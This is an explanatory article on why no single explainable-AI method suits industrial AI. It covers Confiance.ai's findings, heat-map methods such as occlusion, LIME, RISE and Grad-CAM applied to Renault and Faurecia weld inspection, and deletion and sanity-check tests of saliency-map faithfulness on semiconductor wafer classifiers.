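# Why no single method yet explains industrial AI across data types

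## What Confiance.ai found in 2022, and what an explanation has to do

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a model produced a given output. It is needed mainly for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large numbers of weights learned in training that nobody can read as reasons. An explanation method takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of why the model produced it. CNIL's *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, an introduction from the French data protection authority, gives a figure of 5,500 papers on such methods for 2024 alone. A manufacturer still has to decide which method suits a model that inspects parts or monitors a machine.

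In *The wall of safety for AI*, presented at the SafeAI workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022) described Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. They reported that the programme had analysed and tested about a dozen available explanation methods and tools, and that none brought "a full solution". They paired kinds of explanation with kinds of data and model: saliency maps for images, logic-based explanations for numerical data, and text for knowledge-based approaches.

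A saliency map is a heat map over an input, usually an image, that scores how much each part mattered to the output. On a photograph of a machined part, it might highlight a scratch. A logic-based explanation of a row of sensor readings identifies a few readings that, if held at their present values, guarantee the output for any values of the other readings within a stated range. This set is an abductive explanation if removing any reading from it would break the guarantee. A knowledge-based model draws its conclusions from rules, an ontology (a formal vocabulary of things and their relations) or a knowledge graph (a store of facts as linked entities) written by people. Its explanation can be a sentence that restates the rules it applied.

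### How much weight the finding can bear

The paper does not report how each of the dozen methods performed. It names four of them (RISE, LIME, Occlusion and KernelSHAP), all in connection with a single image task, and gives neither the criteria for a full solution nor a list of failures. A reader cannot tell whether a given method fell short because it was slow, was wrong about the model, or made no sense to a factory inspector. The 2022 finding is therefore a reported judgement by people close to the work, which others cannot check or repeat. Criteria were available at the time, since *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review from the same winter, sorts ways of testing explanations under twelve properties, including whether an explanation conveys its own uncertainty and whether it suits the user's needs.

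The sentence illustrates one of more than 40 technical challenges on the programme's list, which was to find methods of explanation that meet the needs of users, designers and certifiers. By that standard, a heat map could serve a developer well and still be only a partial solution. A sharper heat map would not overturn the finding, since part of the difficulty is the variety of people who want explanations.

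The evidence was also preliminary, because Braunschweig and colleagues were reporting after less than a year of work. In that time the programme studied mainly neural networks, on images, time series and structured data, and it planned to study knowledge-based models later. The pairing of text with knowledge-based models was therefore probably based on reading and trials of tools, not on an industrial case. A dozen methods is also a small sample. Xplique, one of the two software libraries the programme used on its image task, held more than 14 methods of a single family by April 2024, according to a presentation by DEEL (2024), the French and Québécois research project that helped develop it.

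The three pairings did not cover the whole field, and the original list ends in "etc." Confiance.ai also supported *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of methods that explain an output by showing real examples from the data, such as an earlier part that the model treats as similar. The 2022 paper ends with a milder claim than its best-known sentence, namely that mathematical approaches to explainability could help with qualification, the process of showing that a component is fit for its intended use.

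### The programme and what came after it

Confiance.ai started in 2021 with funding from France 2030, a state investment plan. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists thirteen founding members, including the companies Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo and the public research bodies CEA and Inria. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute, led the work, and the wider group grew to about fifty partners. Companies supplied the test cases. Valeo provided road scenes, Airbus aerial photographs, and Safran possible flaws in inspected parts. Renault provided a weld-inspection system that classified well but that the factory's quality management did not trust. Airbus also provided a neural network used in place of the large look-up table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

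Confiance.ai planned to add video, audio and text after the first year, along with knowledge-based models and hybrids of rules and learning. It carried out part of this plan, later working on sentiment analysis of social media posts. But in March 2024, months before the programme ended, the partners still named hybrid AI as a subject for new projects, and the engineering method they published was for systems that learn from data. Knowledge-based models, and with them the third pairing, seem to have received the least attention.

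The programme ended in September 2024, according to IRT Saint Exupéry, one of its founding institutes. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit in Brussels, now maintains its results. The association was created in September 2025 and took over more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, according to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025).

Later documents do not show whether the 2022 verdict changed. The abstract of the programme's closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), describes guidelines, software and a complete method for engineering machine-learning components, but gives no new judgement on explanation methods. The March 2024 announcement lists "explicability" among nine groups of components, which shows that the programme had tools to offer but not how well they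 worked. The closest thing to an update is *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the British research network RAi UK in partnership with the new association. It says that general-purpose explainability toolkits are becoming available but often miss the certification and compliance requirements of high-stakes sectors. This criticism is also a judgement, based on a review of past projects and a workshop rather than on tests.

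### What an explanation is an explanation of

Some models need no separate explanation method. For example, a maintenance program might have the rule "if the bearing stays above 90 °C for ten minutes, raise an alarm". Anyone who reads the rule knows why the alarm went off. A neural network that raises the same alarm from two hundred sensor channels has no such rule to read, so engineers use a post-hoc explanation, which they compute after the model is trained. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also distinguishes models that people can follow directly from models that need a further method to explain their behaviour.

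This only roughly matches the distinction between written rules and machine learning. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* says that conventional checks can handle simple rule-based systems, such as those in predictive maintenance. It says layered ontologies and advanced reasoning engines are harder to check this way because of how their rules interact, even though every rule can be read. A knowledge-based model may therefore need explaining too.

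Many post-hoc methods work on features, which are the individual input values a model receives, such as a sensor reading, a table column or a pixel. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. For images, the result is called a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might state that an alarm would not have sounded if the vibration had been a tenth lower.

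Explanations also differ in scope. Some cover one decision, such as why the model flagged pump 7 this morning, and others cover the whole model, such as which readings it relies on across all pumps. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study from breast cancer care, notes that the literature commonly calls the first kind local and the second global. The four methods that Braunschweig and colleagues name are all local. Sensible local explanations for a hundred pumps are encouraging, but they do not show how the model will treat the next pump.

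The most important distinction for judging an explanation method is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes faithfulness as how accurately a method identifies the input features behind a prediction. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a model rejects a metal casting and the heat map highlights a visible crack, which satisfies the inspector. But suppose technicians had circled the cracks in chalk before taking the training photographs, and the model had learned to look for chalk. The heat map would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the chalk, which would look absurd to the inspector but show the developer what had gone wrong.

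Industrial research often shows only that an explanation is plausible. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly show heat maps that highlight "the right region" and do not test whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction. In the 2022 paper, Braunschweig and colleagues suggest that an explanation can convince a quality manager that the system decides "based on the right observation". The explanation justifies that conviction only if it is faithful, which a picture alone cannot establish.

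Faithfulness is hard to test because, as *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) points out, real data come without a correct explanation to compare against. As a substitute, researchers can blank out the highlighted region and see whether the output changes, although a blanked image may be unlike anything in the model's training data. They can also study people. The same review describes a 2017 scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that evaluates explanations with end users doing their real work, with lay people doing simplified tasks, or with formal proxies that involve no people. A method may do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

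### Who asks for explanations

Four kinds of people recur in industrial projects, including developers and line inspectors. Developers want to find faults in the model before it leaves the laboratory. They have time to study odd cases and can tolerate an ugly or technical explanation. Line inspectors must decide quickly whether to accept the model's verdict on a part. ITEA, a European software research programme, addresses a similar group, plant operators, in its guidebook for process industries. Operators need explanations they can act on, in the terms of their own plant, and these explanations must respect the order and timing of events as well as the values. The guidebook also notes a lack of practical guidance.

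A quality manager decides whether the system may be used on the line at all. That decision concerns all the parts still to come, so explanations of single parts help only as a sample. The certifier, who works for an authority or an independent body, needs an argument that will withstand scrutiny. Confiance.ai adopted assurance cases for this purpose. Engineers break a broad claim such as "the system is safe in its intended conditions" into smaller claims that are easier to demonstrate, and attach evidence to each. An explanation can be part of that evidence. Thales, for example, lists explainability analysis as one verification activity, alongside robustness tests and checks that the tests cover the intended operating conditions.

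Raymond argues in *Structured assessment of needs, requirements, and constraints in explainable artificial intelligence*, a Québec thesis, that a company should write down its requirements for explanations as it does for any other part of a system, starting from the people who will receive them. Without such a specification, it is hard to say what would count as a full solution.

Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Neither article prescribes an explanation method or a minimum score for faithfulness. Under Article 6, an industrial system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo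 third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in the Act. It also counts if it serves a use on a separate list, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A model that inspects parts in a factory does not qualify merely because the parts matter for safety, and for aircraft and road vehicles the Act leaves most of the detail to the rules of those sectors. RAi UK expected the Act to apply in full from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the *National Law Review* in July 2026, reports that an amending law has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components.

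### Four questions for any industrial case

A heat map shows which parts of an image the model used as evidence, but not what the model inferred from them or what would have reversed its decision. Much disappointment with explanation methods may come from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Explanation methods differ in what they guarantee. An abductive explanation comes with a proof that holds within a stated range of inputs. Most feature attributions are estimates, and their numbers can look equally exact whether or not they are faithful to the model.

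Explanation methods can require a lot of computing time or expert work. Many run the model repeatedly on altered copies of the input, which is acceptable in a laboratory but can be too slow on a production line. Logical proofs become harder as models grow. Experts have to spend time writing knowledge graphs and rules and keeping them current.

A developer, an inspector, a quality manager and a certifier may need different things from the same explanation. Only trials with such people can show whether it improves their decisions, and results so far are mixed.

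## Heat maps for weld inspection at Renault

Renault supplied the case on which Confiance.ai tried explanation methods for images. Cameras on the production line photograph chassis welds, which matter for the vehicle's safety, and a neural network classifies each weld as sound or defective to help the operator who checks it. Renault used a neural network because people who are not software specialists can train one. Braunschweig and colleagues call the classifier's performance "very good" but give no figure. The programme set out to build arguments that would overcome distrust among the factory's quality managers.

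The managers had some reason to hesitate, because high accuracy means little when defects are rare. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later description of the same use case, covers about 114,000 photographs, of which 1.4 per cent show a defective weld. A program that labelled every weld as sound would be right about 98.6 per cent of them without finding a single defect.

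The two kinds of error also carry very different penalties. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the scoring rules for a 2025 public competition on Renault's welds, sets a penalty of 3,000 for passing a defective weld and 30 for rejecting a sound one. A model may also answer "unknown", which sends the photograph to the operator. The penalty is then 20 if the weld is sound and 41 if it is defective. Correctly passing a sound weld carries a penalty of 0.4. Under these rules, a model should pass a weld only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7 per cent. A quality manager therefore needs evidence about rare failures, which an average score does not provide.

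### How occlusion, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM work

The programme applied occlusion, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP to the weld photographs using the libraries Xplique and GemsAI, from DEEL and ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. All four methods hide parts of a photograph, run the model again and record how its score changes, so they need only the model's inputs and outputs. Xplique also includes Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, but Braunschweig and colleagues do not mention it.

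**Occlusion** is the simplest method. An engineer chooses a patch size, a step length and a filling, such as plain grey. The software covers one corner of the photograph with the patch, runs the model and notes how far the defect score falls. It then moves the patch one step and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. The map is hottest where the score fell most.

On a photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a patch 120 pixels wide needs 144 runs if it moves by its own width each time, and 527 if it moves by half its width. A hundred pixels correspond to about 5 millimetres in Renault's images, so this patch would cover roughly 6 millimetres of metal. A smaller patch gives a finer map but needs more runs, and it may leave enough of a defect visible for the score to stay the same. The patch's filling also matters, because the model might treat a grey square on a sound weld as a hole.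 *Xplique*, a presentation by the library's developers, Fel, Hervier and colleagues, describes occlusion as hard to tune but always good to have.

**LIME** first divides the photograph into segments of similar colour and texture. It makes many copies with random segments hidden and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

predicted score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

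Here zⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and b is a constant. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The fitted weights w become the heat map, where a large positive weight means that the segment's presence raises the defect score. The sum approximates the model only for variations of this one photograph. The heat map's detail also depends on the segments, since a thin crack that shares a segment with clean metal gets the same weight as the metal. KernelSHAP fits a similar sum but weights the copies differently, so that the fitted weights estimate Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the segments could be revealed.

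**RISE** also uses random masks but fits no simpler model. The software draws a coarse grid, keeps each cell visible with a fixed probability p and hides the rest. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which softens the edges of the cells, and shifts it by a random amount so that the edges do not always fall in the same place. It applies the mask to the photograph, runs the model and starts again with a new mask. After N masks, it calculates the importance S of each pixel c:

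S(c) = (1 / (N × p)) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ mᵢ) × mᵢ(c)

In this formula, x is the photograph, mᵢ is the i-th mask and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The function f gives the model's score for "defective", and mᵢ(c) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel c visible, 0 if it hides it and a value in between at a soft edge. The sum runs over all N masks. Since each pixel is visible in about N × p of them, S(c) is roughly the average score of the copies in which pixel c was visible.

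Fel and colleagues give about 8,000 as the usual number of masks. The Renault competition's *FAQ* limited a model to one twelfth of a second per photograph. At that speed, running 8,000 masked copies one after another would take about eleven minutes per weld. Hardware that processes many copies at once would shorten this.

**Grad-CAM** works on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Inside such a network, each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids that record where some learned pattern occurs in the photograph. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and calculates how much the defect score would change with a small change to each value in them. It averages these gradients over each feature map to get one weight αₖ per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

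L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the result L to the size of the photograph. The whole process takes one run of the model forwards and about half a run backwards, so it could keep pace with a production line. But the smooth maps can look more precise than they are. A standard ResNet-50, a common image network, shrinks a photograph 32-fold along each side by its last convolutional layer. An image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a grid of 4 by 4, and the heat map spreads those sixteen numbers over more than 16,000 pixels.

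Carmakers buy some of their AI ready-made, which can leave their engineers without access to the model's internals. Braunschweig and colleagues mention smart cameras whose source code and training data the buyer cannot see. Grad-CAM needs the model's internals, so it cannot be used on such a camera. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP remain possible in principle, but only if the engineer can feed altered photographs to the camera's model and read a score, because a verdict of "sound" or "defective" does not show small changes in that score. For these products, the programme expected to offer buyers good questions to ask the supplier more than tools.

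### A false difference in a RISE map

RISE can produce a misleading map even when every run of the model is correct. For example, suppose a photograph has only four cells, A to D, and the defect is in A. The model gives a defect score of 0.9 whenever A is visible and 0.1 otherwise, so the other three cells have no effect.

An engineer runs RISE with four masks that each leave two cells visible: AB, AC, BD and CD. The scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A cell's importance is the average score of the masks that show it, so A gets 0.9. B and C are each visible once with A and once without it, so they get 0.5. D is visible only in the masks without A and gets 0.1. With all six possible pairs, B, C and D each appear once with A and twice without it, so they all get (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37.

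| Masks | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AC, BD, CD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All six pairs | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The map from four masks shows B and C as moderately important and D as unimportant, although the model treats all three alike. The difference came entirely from the sampling, because no mask showed D together with A. LIME would also struggle with these masks, because each shows exactly one of A and D, so the results fit "A raises the score" and "D lowers the score" equally well.

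Even with all six masks, cells that have no effect score 0.37 rather than zero. This is a background level, and only differences from it are informative. A colour scale that starts at zero would make the whole photograph look somewhat important.

More masks reduce the sampling error, but slowly. If RISE keeps each cell independently with a probability of one half, the background level in this example is 0.5. The typical error around it is about 0.4 / √(N/2), which is 0.06 after 100 masks and 0.006 after 8,000. That is accurate enough to find A, but not a small weld defect such as a pore that changes the score by only 0.01. An engineer can check for noise by running RISE twice with different random masks, since patches that appear in only one of the maps are probably noise.

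Methods can also disagree when none of them makes a sampling error. Suppose the weld has two holes, in A and B, and either is enough for a score of 0.9. Occlusion, which hides one cell at a time, finds no change and produces a blank map. RISE with all six pairs scores A and B at 0.9 and C and D at 0.63. Fel and colleagues advise engineers always to use several methods, and a case like this is one reason. But when two maps differ, the engineer has to know how each method works to decide which map to believe.

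### What the maps showed at Renault

Braunschweig and colleagues publish a heat map of a weld and conclude that the system focuses particularly on a certain part of the weld when classifying it. They do not say how many welds they examined, whether the four methods agreed, or whether the quality managers changed their minds. The map is some evidence that the model was not relying on the background of that photograph.

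Heat maps have three proposed uses in weld inspection. Developers could use them to check that the model behaves properly, line inspectors could use them when checking quality, and the factory could use them to convince the quality manager. The developers' use is the easiest to justify, because if the hot area lies on a clamp instead of the weld, a single map is enough to reveal a fault worth investigating.

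The European Trustworthy AI Foundation reports that operators want to know where in the photograph the system detected a defect, so that they can check it faster. However, a heat map highlights whatever raised the system's score, which may be only one end of a long crack or a mark next to it.

The quality manager probably gains the least from heat maps, despite having the most at stake. In the workflow the foundation describes, operators review every photograph the model labels defective or unknown, and the aim is to spare them those it labels sound. Nobody would therefore look at a heat map for a defective weld that the model had passed, although this error carries the penalty of 3,000. Heat maps could help reduce this error only before deployment, if developers studied missed defects from a test set and found a common cause.

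Later publications add little about the explanations. In March 2024, IRT SystemX announced that the weld case was the first the partners had evaluated end to end, with components for robustness, explainability and monitoring. It said the quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where an operator already monitored the welds, especially for critical welds. It gave no results for the explanation methods.

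*Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, an article from the French public laboratory CEA-List, reports that Renault planned to build a different kind of tool into its quality control process. The tool is AIMOS, software developed by CEA-List that progressively blurs weld photographs or changes their exposure, and checks whether each model's answers stay correct. The engineers used the results to rank models by stability. Such a ranking may be easier to fit into a factory procedure than a heat map, since an engineer can set a limit in advance and see whether the model meets it.

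IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025) invited start-ups, researchers and students to build a classifier for Renault's welds in a public competition. The announcement, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, offered 22,851 photographs of three types of weld seam, only 500 of which showed defective welds. It also promised metrics for how well explanations helped the operator save time.

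The scoring rules of July 2025 contain no metric for explanations. They combine six scores: performance (weight 0.3), robustness (0.25), detection of unusable photographs (0.2), uncertainty (0.15), performance on new types of weld (0.05) and handling of gradual change in the images (0.05). The technical instructions, *How to build your AI component*, specify how a model should return its verdict, its probabilities and a score for unusual images, but provide no field for a heat map.

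The organisers do not give a reason, but the data would have made such a metric difficult. The foundation's description of the larger set of photographs lists a label for each weld and, for about 90 per cent of them, a box around the weld, but mentions no outline of the defect. An automatic test could therefore check whether the heat map highlights the weld, but not whether it highlights the defect. Measuring time saved would have required trials with operators. The foundation adds that a human operator still performs this inspection for legal reasons related to user safety, so a convincing explanation would not by itself have let Renault remove the operator.

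### Faurecia's use of heat maps to raise accuracy

Faurecia, which makes exhaust systems, had already tried a different use of heat maps on welds. Its factories test exhausts for leaks after welding, but the test does not cover four of the welds, which need a visual check. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin, 2021) started from MobileNet, a network that classified photographs of these welds. The client wanted at least 97 per cent accuracy. The network reached that on one weld and came close on another, but its accuracy on the other two was only 57.5 and 80.5 per cent.

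The researchers made Grad-CAM maps of the network's decisions. In one case the network had passed a defective weld, and the map was hot in the wrong region. They also noticed that defective welds tended to produce a smaller hot area than sound ones. To measure this, their software assigned each pixel of the heat map to its nearest colour and calculated the percentage that were red. The original system had chosen the class with the higher score, but the new one passed both class scores and the red percentage to a second classifier, which learned how to combine them. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, performed best overall of the four classifiers they tried.

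| Weld | Original accuracy | With red percentage and XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 98.1% |

All four welds now met the target. The gain of at least 18 per cent stated in the abstract applies only to welds 2 and 3, since the other two improved by less than two percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the heat maps. El Houd and colleagues added the red percentage and a trained classifier at the same time, and they report no run with the classifier alone. Choosing the higher of the two class scores gave an accuracy of 57.5 per cent, perhaps because the network separated the welds fairly well but the dividing line was in the wrong place. A trained classifier could correct that without any heat map. They also found a strong correlation between the red percentage and the class scores, so the percentage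 may have added little new information.

Even if the red percentage did help, it would not show that the network used the right evidence. El Houd and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a reliability test that compares the hot area with the real area of interest. The red percentage does not make this comparison, since a hot patch on a crack gives the same number as a patch of the same size on the background. They treat the heat map as one more measurement for a classifier, which can be useful whether or not anyone understands the map.

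Grad-CAM is still used for weld inspection. *Deep CNN-Based Multi-Class TIG Welding Defect Classification* (2026) applies it to a public dataset of aluminium weld photographs.

### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map of a rejected weld might highlight one edge of the seam. The model may have detected a groove there, which is a real defect, or it may have reacted to a lamp reflection that happened to appear in many photographs of defective welds. The map would be the same in either case, and it would be faithful because the edge determined the score.

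Hiding the edge cannot show whether the model relies on the groove or the reflection, because it removes both. An engineer would have to change one without the other, for example by photographing the same weld under different lighting. This takes more work than running a heat-map library, and someone has to suspect the reflection first. Fel and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, and an inspector who knows about grooves will assume the heat map shows one.

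A model can also use the right evidence but apply the wrong rule. For example, it might reject every weld with a groove longer than two millimetres although the factory's standard allows three. Its heat maps would highlight the grooves and look sensible. To find the error, a quality manager would need to know the groove length at which the model starts rejecting welds, for instance by comparing its results on grooves of increasing length.

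Some newer methods are designed to recover what the model detected. Hervier and Poché (2024) list one of these, CRAFT, among the new features of the Xplique library. CRAFT searches the network's internal activations for recurring visual patterns, called concepts, and illustrates each with pieces of real photographs. For the weld with the hot edge, it might show a row of pieces containing grooves or a row containing reflections. A person still has to interpret the row, and the method needs access to the network's internals, so it can't be used with the bought-in cameras. Hervier and Poché also list a thorough user guide and evaluation on several criteria as future work, so in 2024 engineers had a growing choice of methods but still limited help in choosing between them.

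## Testing heat maps on semiconductor wafers

An engineer with several heat maps of the same weld needs a way to tell which ones show what drove the model's decision. One check is to remove the hottest pixels and see whether the model's confidence falls. In 2026 three researchers at Beijing University of Technology applied this check to networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Some of the heat maps did no better than a random ordering of the pixels.

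### The deletion and insertion tests

The usual form of the check is the deletion test from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Petsiuk and colleagues objected to judging heat maps by the boxes that people draw around objects, since a faithful map of a car might highlight the road beneath it. Their test compares the map only with the model. Software removes the hottest pixels first and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score is better because confidence should drop sharply early on if the map is faithful.

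Suppose an engineer tests two maps of the same wafer and takes five readings:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Confidence, map 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The area between two readings is their average times the width of the step, which is 0.25 here. Adding these areas gives 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.30 for map 1 and 0.25 × (0.95 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.15) = 0.60 for map 2. This score is also the model's average confidence over the whole removal. Map 2 gave high ranks to many pixels that the model did not need.

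The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first, so confidence should rise early and a larger area under the curve is better. Some researchers also reverse the deletion test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the coldest pixels first, so a larger area is better there too. Readers therefore need to know the removal order to interpret a deletion score.

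As with occlusion, whatever replaces the missing pixels can affect the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of an oval patch on a plain background, which a classifier might mistake for a balloon. They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traced part of the fall in confidence to the unnatural look of the altered images rather than to lost information.

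### The sanity checks of 2018

Two cruder tests from the same year check only whether a heat map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top layer down, and remade the heat map at each stage. In the second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. An explanation that hardly changes in either test cannot help debug the model.

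Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a small change to each pixel, and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps still showed crisp outlines of the object after the network's learned weights were randomised, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model. For Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, the result depended on the measure. Its maps still looked like the originals after randomisation, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, no longer matched.

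Later papers questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version in which each image contains several objects. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the weights are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised starting the randomisation at the top layer. Researchers still use the tests, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, cites their shortcomings and treats them as a complementary diagnostic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing interpretability findings in general with those from a randomised network, but calls this "a low bar".

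### Four networks and 172,950 wafer maps

Chipmakers test the chips on a finished wafer and plot the results as a map of passes and failures. A ring of failures around the edge, for example, suggests a different production fault from failures along a scratch. The public WM-811K collection has 811,457 such maps. People have labelled 172,950 of them, about 85 per cent as "none" and the rest as one of eight defect patterns.

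In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a May 2026 preprint, Sibo Jia, Zihang Zhao and Kunrong Li trained four neural networks on these maps, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. ResNet18 (with an added attention module) and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained each network three times from different random starting points, or seeds. They kept all wafers from the same production lot together so that the test set would not contain near-copies of training wafers. One Swin-Tiny run failed to learn, so they replaced it with a run from another seed.

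The study paired the two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny with Grad-CAM, and ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout. ViT-Tiny cuts a wafer map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and adds a summary token that collects information from them. In each of twelve layers, every patch and the summary token take in a weighted mixture of the others. The final classifier uses only the summary token. Attention Rollout uses the mixing weights, called attention, to estimate how much information from each patch reached that token.

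Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised the method for text. For each layer l, the software averages the attention weights of the layer's parallel units into one table Wₗ. Each slot also carries its own content forward unchanged, so the software mixes the table in equal parts with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

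R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The summary token's row in R becomes the heat map. For example, suppose a model has two layers and two patches, P and Q. In the first layer, Q attends only to P, so Q becomes half P and half Q. In the second layer, the summary token attends only to Q and takes half its content from it. Rollout assigns a quarter each to P and Q, although the summary token never attended to P directly. The last layer's attention weights alone would highlight only Q.

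Abnar and Zuidema warned that Rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. It leaves out everything a layer does apart from attention, and it produces the same map for every class. In their tests, Rollout's ranking of the words on a grammar task had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, against 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, but on a sentiment task its correlation with gradients was only 0.13. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats Rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of everything the network computes.

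### Heat maps no better than chance

The deletion test used 594 wafer maps for each kind of network. It removed pixels in 20 steps by setting them to zero, the background value in these data.

| Network | Explainer | Balanced accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
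| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |

ViT-Tiny with Rollout had the best deletion score in eight of the nine classes. The exception was "near-full", where the defect covers almost the whole wafer, leaving little to locate. The gap is large compared with the effect of changing the seed, which moved no network's average by more than 0.035. Removing the hottest tenth of the pixels lowered ViT-Tiny's confidence by 0.49 and ResNet18's by 0.05.

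So the worst classifier had the most faithful maps. A weak network might get a misleadingly good score by relying on fewer pixels, so Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly. The results were almost the same, with ViT-Tiny scoring 0.216 and the others between 0.45 and 0.55.

Removing pixels in random order gave ResNet18 a score of 0.498, against 0.486 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. For DenseNet121, random order did slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 0.508 against 0.544. This may be because the heat maps barely changed with the type of defect. ResNet18's had nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner for every class of wafer, and DenseNet121's had a blob in one of the lower corners. When such a heat map is laid over a wafer image, the defect pattern shows through the blob, so the blob can look like a response to the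 defect.

Grad-CAM had passed the sanity checks of 2018. The blobs in its heat maps are consistent with that result, since they differed between the two networks and so presumably depended on the weights. But they hardly depended on the wafer, and those checks do not test whether a heat map depends on the input.

### Matching the explainer to the network

Jia and colleagues had predicted that Rollout would do well. Their native-readout hypothesis holds that an explainer is more faithful the more directly it reads the parts of the network that carry the decision. In ViT-Tiny, attention weights route information to the summary token. Rollout reads those weights directly, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance indirectly from gradients.

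They used Swin-Tiny to test whether this depends on the type of network or on how the network reaches its answer. Swin-Tiny is a transformer, but it has no summary token and classifies from a shrinking grid of feature maps, as a convolutional network does. They predicted that Grad-CAM would suit it, and they count Grad-CAM's score of 0.432 as support. This is weak evidence, because random order scored 0.475 on the same network. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 in their standard form shrink an image by the same factor, which would be consistent with blobs that fill one corner. Much of Rollout's advantage might therefore come from its finer grid.

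Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about the same as random order, although the patches are as fine as Rollout's. But the researchers' published example is a blank map, which ranks no pixels, so a score near chance was inevitable. A more informative experiment on the same network used attention weights from the last layer alone. These scored 0.367, clearly worse than the full Rollout, so following the information through all twelve layers does help.

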